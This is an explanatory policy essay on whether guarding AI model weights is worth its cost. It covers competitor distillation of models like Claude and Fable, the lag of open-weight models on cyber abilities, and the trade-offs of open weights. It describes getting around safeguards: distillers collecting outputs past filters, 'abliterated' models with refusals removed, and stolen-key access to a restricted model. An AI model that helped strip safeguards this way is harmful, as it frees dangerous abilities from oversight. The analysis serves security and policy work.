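A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still find a rival selling similar abilities a few months later. The rival can train its own model on answers from the developer's public service, learn the developer's methods from former staff and published papers, or wait for somebody to publish the weights of a similar model. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a recurring cycle in which one company pulls ahead, the others work out how it did so, and the gap closes. "Nothing stays secret forever", the analysts write, so the only question is how long each secret lasts. On this view, expensive security protects weights that will soon be worth very little.

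### Copying a model through its answers

In April testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one model to produce outputs that can serve as training data for another. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small academic case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A developer can also have the stronger model mark the weaker one's attempts and reward the good ones in training.

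Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

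The US government took up the accusation. According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026), White House technology official Michael Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. In September, an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy.

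China denies this. On 27 July, its Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It also pointed out the short time between the American and Chinese releases. Such a short gap makes it unlikely that a company built a whole model from a rival's answers, but a few weeks could be enough to improve a nearly finished one. In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

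Outsiders can't check most of the American evidence, and the agencies' advisory contains at least one claim that can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and R1 came out early that year. The general accusation is still plausible, because several American developers have reported distillation campaigns and Reuters found Chinese researchers describing the technique in their papers.

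It is much less clear how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described is very mixed. Nobody appears to have published a measurement that separates distillation from the other causes.

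### What the answers leave out

A rival that distills a stronger model can train only on the answers that model gives. If filters block requests for help with hacking, the rival's training data won't include answers to them. The rival also needs a capable model of its own and enough computing power to train it.

The best available evidence comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which two government institutes compared K3 with the leading American models, whose safeguards they had switched off. In one test, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code of the attacker's choosing on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed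 an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models.

Moonshot, by contrast, claims that K3 performs near the frontier on several general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the mismatch, because Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking answers out of the data. This is a reasonable guess, but Moonshot may have had less computing power or put less effort into K3's hacking ability. If the guess is right, it supports guarding the weights, because stealing them would have given a thief the hacking ability that the public service withheld.

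Securing weights does almost nothing to stop distillation. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges came to about 64 gigabytes of text. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out that much in 23 minutes, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't catch it. Rechecking the answers wouldn't help either, because they are genuine model outputs.

To counter distillation, developers look for thousands of accounts sending similar requests, and have begun to hide or summarise their models' written reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Even a 99% cut to 16 million exchanges would leave 160,000, slightly more than DeepSeek's whole reported campaign. The article also relays unverified reports that Chinese companies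 had switched to OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that a rival can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. This is harder to stop because those people were legitimate customers.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

A rival who learns how a developer trains its models can train its own the same way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* counts improvements at any stage as insights, whether a better network design, a better way to train a finished model further, or a more efficient way to run it. The report lists 44 attack vectors against insights, compared with 38 against weights, and its five security levels for insights add to those for weights.

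Ideas are harder to guard than a weights file because they exist in many places. A training method may be in the code, in a slide presentation and in the heads of everyone who worked on it. RAND's experts considered leaks through people and careless procedures highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, even amateurs. They also noted that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to give away at a party. A developer can limit access to its weights to a few interfaces, but its researchers may leave and take what they know to a competitor.

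However, a stolen idea is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company that learned all its rival's methods but had a tenth of the computing power would still be well behind. RAND cites research on models from 2012 to 2023 in which better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the company's methods would have to be about 27 months ahead of its rival's (8 × log₂ 10) to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, and it could not get ahead by copying them.

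Someone who steals the weights can skip the training and can also learn some of the methods behind them. RAND points out that ideas can still be worth more than weights in the long run, because a company can apply them to every model it builds afterwards. Ideas leak easily, which is a good reason to guard them too, but it doesn't justify leaving the weights exposed.

### How long until an open model catches up?

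In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its previous estimate. It measured the lag on an index that combines many tests of ability. The lag has varied a good deal. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on one programming benchmark and found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first strong open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, arrived four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

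These estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. A developer can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on similar material, without making the model much more useful. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade the models' performance.

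For security, open-weight models' lag on dangerous abilities matters more than their lag on general ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier in network simulations. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer simulations. In 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

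The institute warns that readers can't apply these figures to other abilities, such as biology, or use them to predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 later completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, but it failed on the browser attacks, so it hadn't caught up overall.

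General and dangerous abilities are easy to confuse. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with K3, which was released ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But Amodei was talking about hacking, where the government tests found K3 far behind, so its release didn't prove him wrong.

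### What theft adds

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that its filters hide from customers. Distillation produces an imitation that may be good at coding but weak in the areas the developer most wanted to protect. In a cable that Reuters describes in *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, US State Department diplomats similarly wrote that distilled models may seem comparable on some tests but do not match the original's full performance.

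Weight theft matters most for models that a developer doesn't sell. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, and its methods may still be unpublished, so a rival would have to reach the same ability independently or steal the weights. A theft could have undone Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in a day. But the contractors who used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview for two weeks could have collected its answers without touching its weights, so a developer that restricts a model also has to guard access to it.

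Security can also delay the spread of capabilities for longer than the published lags suggest. Epoch AI and UK AISI measure from the day a closed model is released, but a thief could steal its weights weeks or months earlier, as soon as training ends.

### What a few months are worth

UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders who have the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards, so its value depends on whether they use that time.

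Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in the software of 1,000 hospitals, and attackers who get such a model will sooner or later attack every hospital that hasn't fixed the flaw. Defenders have early access to the model, and each month they fix a share r of the hospitals that remain. If someone steals the model the day it is finished and uses it at once, all 1,000 are exposed. If nobody steals it, attackers must wait m months for an open model of equal ability. Preventing the theft then protects this many hospitals:

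1,000 × (1 − (1 − r)^m)

| Share of remaining hospitals fixed each month | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 185 | 302 | 460 |
| 20% | 590 | 790 | 931 |

If defenders do nothing in the meantime, guarding the weights only postpones the attacks. Defenders who fix 20% of the hospitals each month protect more of them during a four-month lag than defenders who fix 5% each month during a twelve-month lag.

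The earlier example of a security measure can be used to estimate this in dollars. The measure cost $300 million a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 10% to 4%, and a theft would have cost the company itself $2 billion. Suppose each attack on a hospital does $10 million of damage. With a four-month lag and 5% of hospitals fixed each month, the measure saves an average of $231 million a year, less than it costs. If defenders fix 20% of hospitals each month, it saves $474 million. The measure breaks even at a lag of about seven months at the 5% rate and less than two months at the 20% rate.

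These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a short lag doesn't settle whether guarding weights helps, and why protection has to begin early. If defenders fix 20% of the remaining vulnerable hospitals each month and the lag is four months, stopping a theft on the first day protects 590 hospitals. Stopping one three months later protects only 102, because defenders have already fixed many of the others and an open model is a month away.

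The example suits software flaws, which people can fix. A model that helped somebody design a virus would be harder to prepare for, since vaccines and hospital capacity take longer to produce than a software update. Postponing an epidemic by four months would still help, but much less if no one used the time to prepare. However, the example assumes that an equally dangerous open model always arrives. If developers don't publish models with a certain ability, the lag for that ability could last for years.

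### The case for open weights

People who want weights made public have strong arguments. UK AISI says that users of an open model can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research is possible only with the weights. Open models can also be very cheap. A long run in one of the institute's network simulations cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

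CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Hugging Face's experience supports their case, because closed models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. Anthropic's Amodei replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Both sides have commercial interests, because Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

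Publishing weights also carries risks, because other people can remove a model's refusals. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the word "abliterated", which describes a model altered in this way. A developer that publishes a dangerous model has to assume that someone will release a version without refusals.

Guarding weights well still matters when capabilities spread in other ways. Publication gives a model to researchers, small companies and defenders as well as attackers, while theft by an intelligence service gives it only to that service. A developer can also test a model first and publish it if the results are reassuring, but theft removes that choice. The Trump administration draws a similar distinction for distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), it supports open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of covertly copying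 Fable.

A more difficult objection is that strict security concentrates power. If only a few dozen people can access the most capable model's weights, and only its developer and perhaps one government can use it, outsiders may not know what it can do or what its owners are doing with it. The owners could also use a security rule as an excuse not to answer awkward questions. Open models don't have this problem, because anyone with suitable hardware can test them and publish the results.

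Weak security would be a bad remedy, though, because theft moves power to whoever is best at stealing. Letting independent evaluators work inside the protected system and publish their conclusions would be better. This only partly answers the objection, because evaluators can report a company's misuse of a model but can't stop it or give the public the benefits of using the model. The objection is therefore strongest against keeping a very capable model secret for a long time, and much weaker against guarding the weights of a model the public can already use.

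### When is the duty worth its cost?

Strict security costs money and slows research, so the duty to guard weights should depend on how much more a thief could do with them than with the best open models and the developer's own public service. If an open model already has the same dangerous abilities, the public gains little from strict security, and the developer can decide how strongly to protect its commercial secrets. If only filters prevent customers from using a dangerous ability, the weights should have at least SL3 protection, which should stop criminals and most insiders. If the developer has withheld a model because it is too dangerous to sell, theft is one of the few quick ways to get it, and the case for SL4 or higher is strong even if the developer's lead may last only months.

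Regulators should measure that gap separately for hacking, biology and any other danger that concerns them, because an average across many tests could exempt a model that is still far ahead in the one ability that matters. They should also apply the duty before training ends, and make sure that defenders such as hospitals and software companies get early access to what the model can find, because otherwise the security may only delay the harm.
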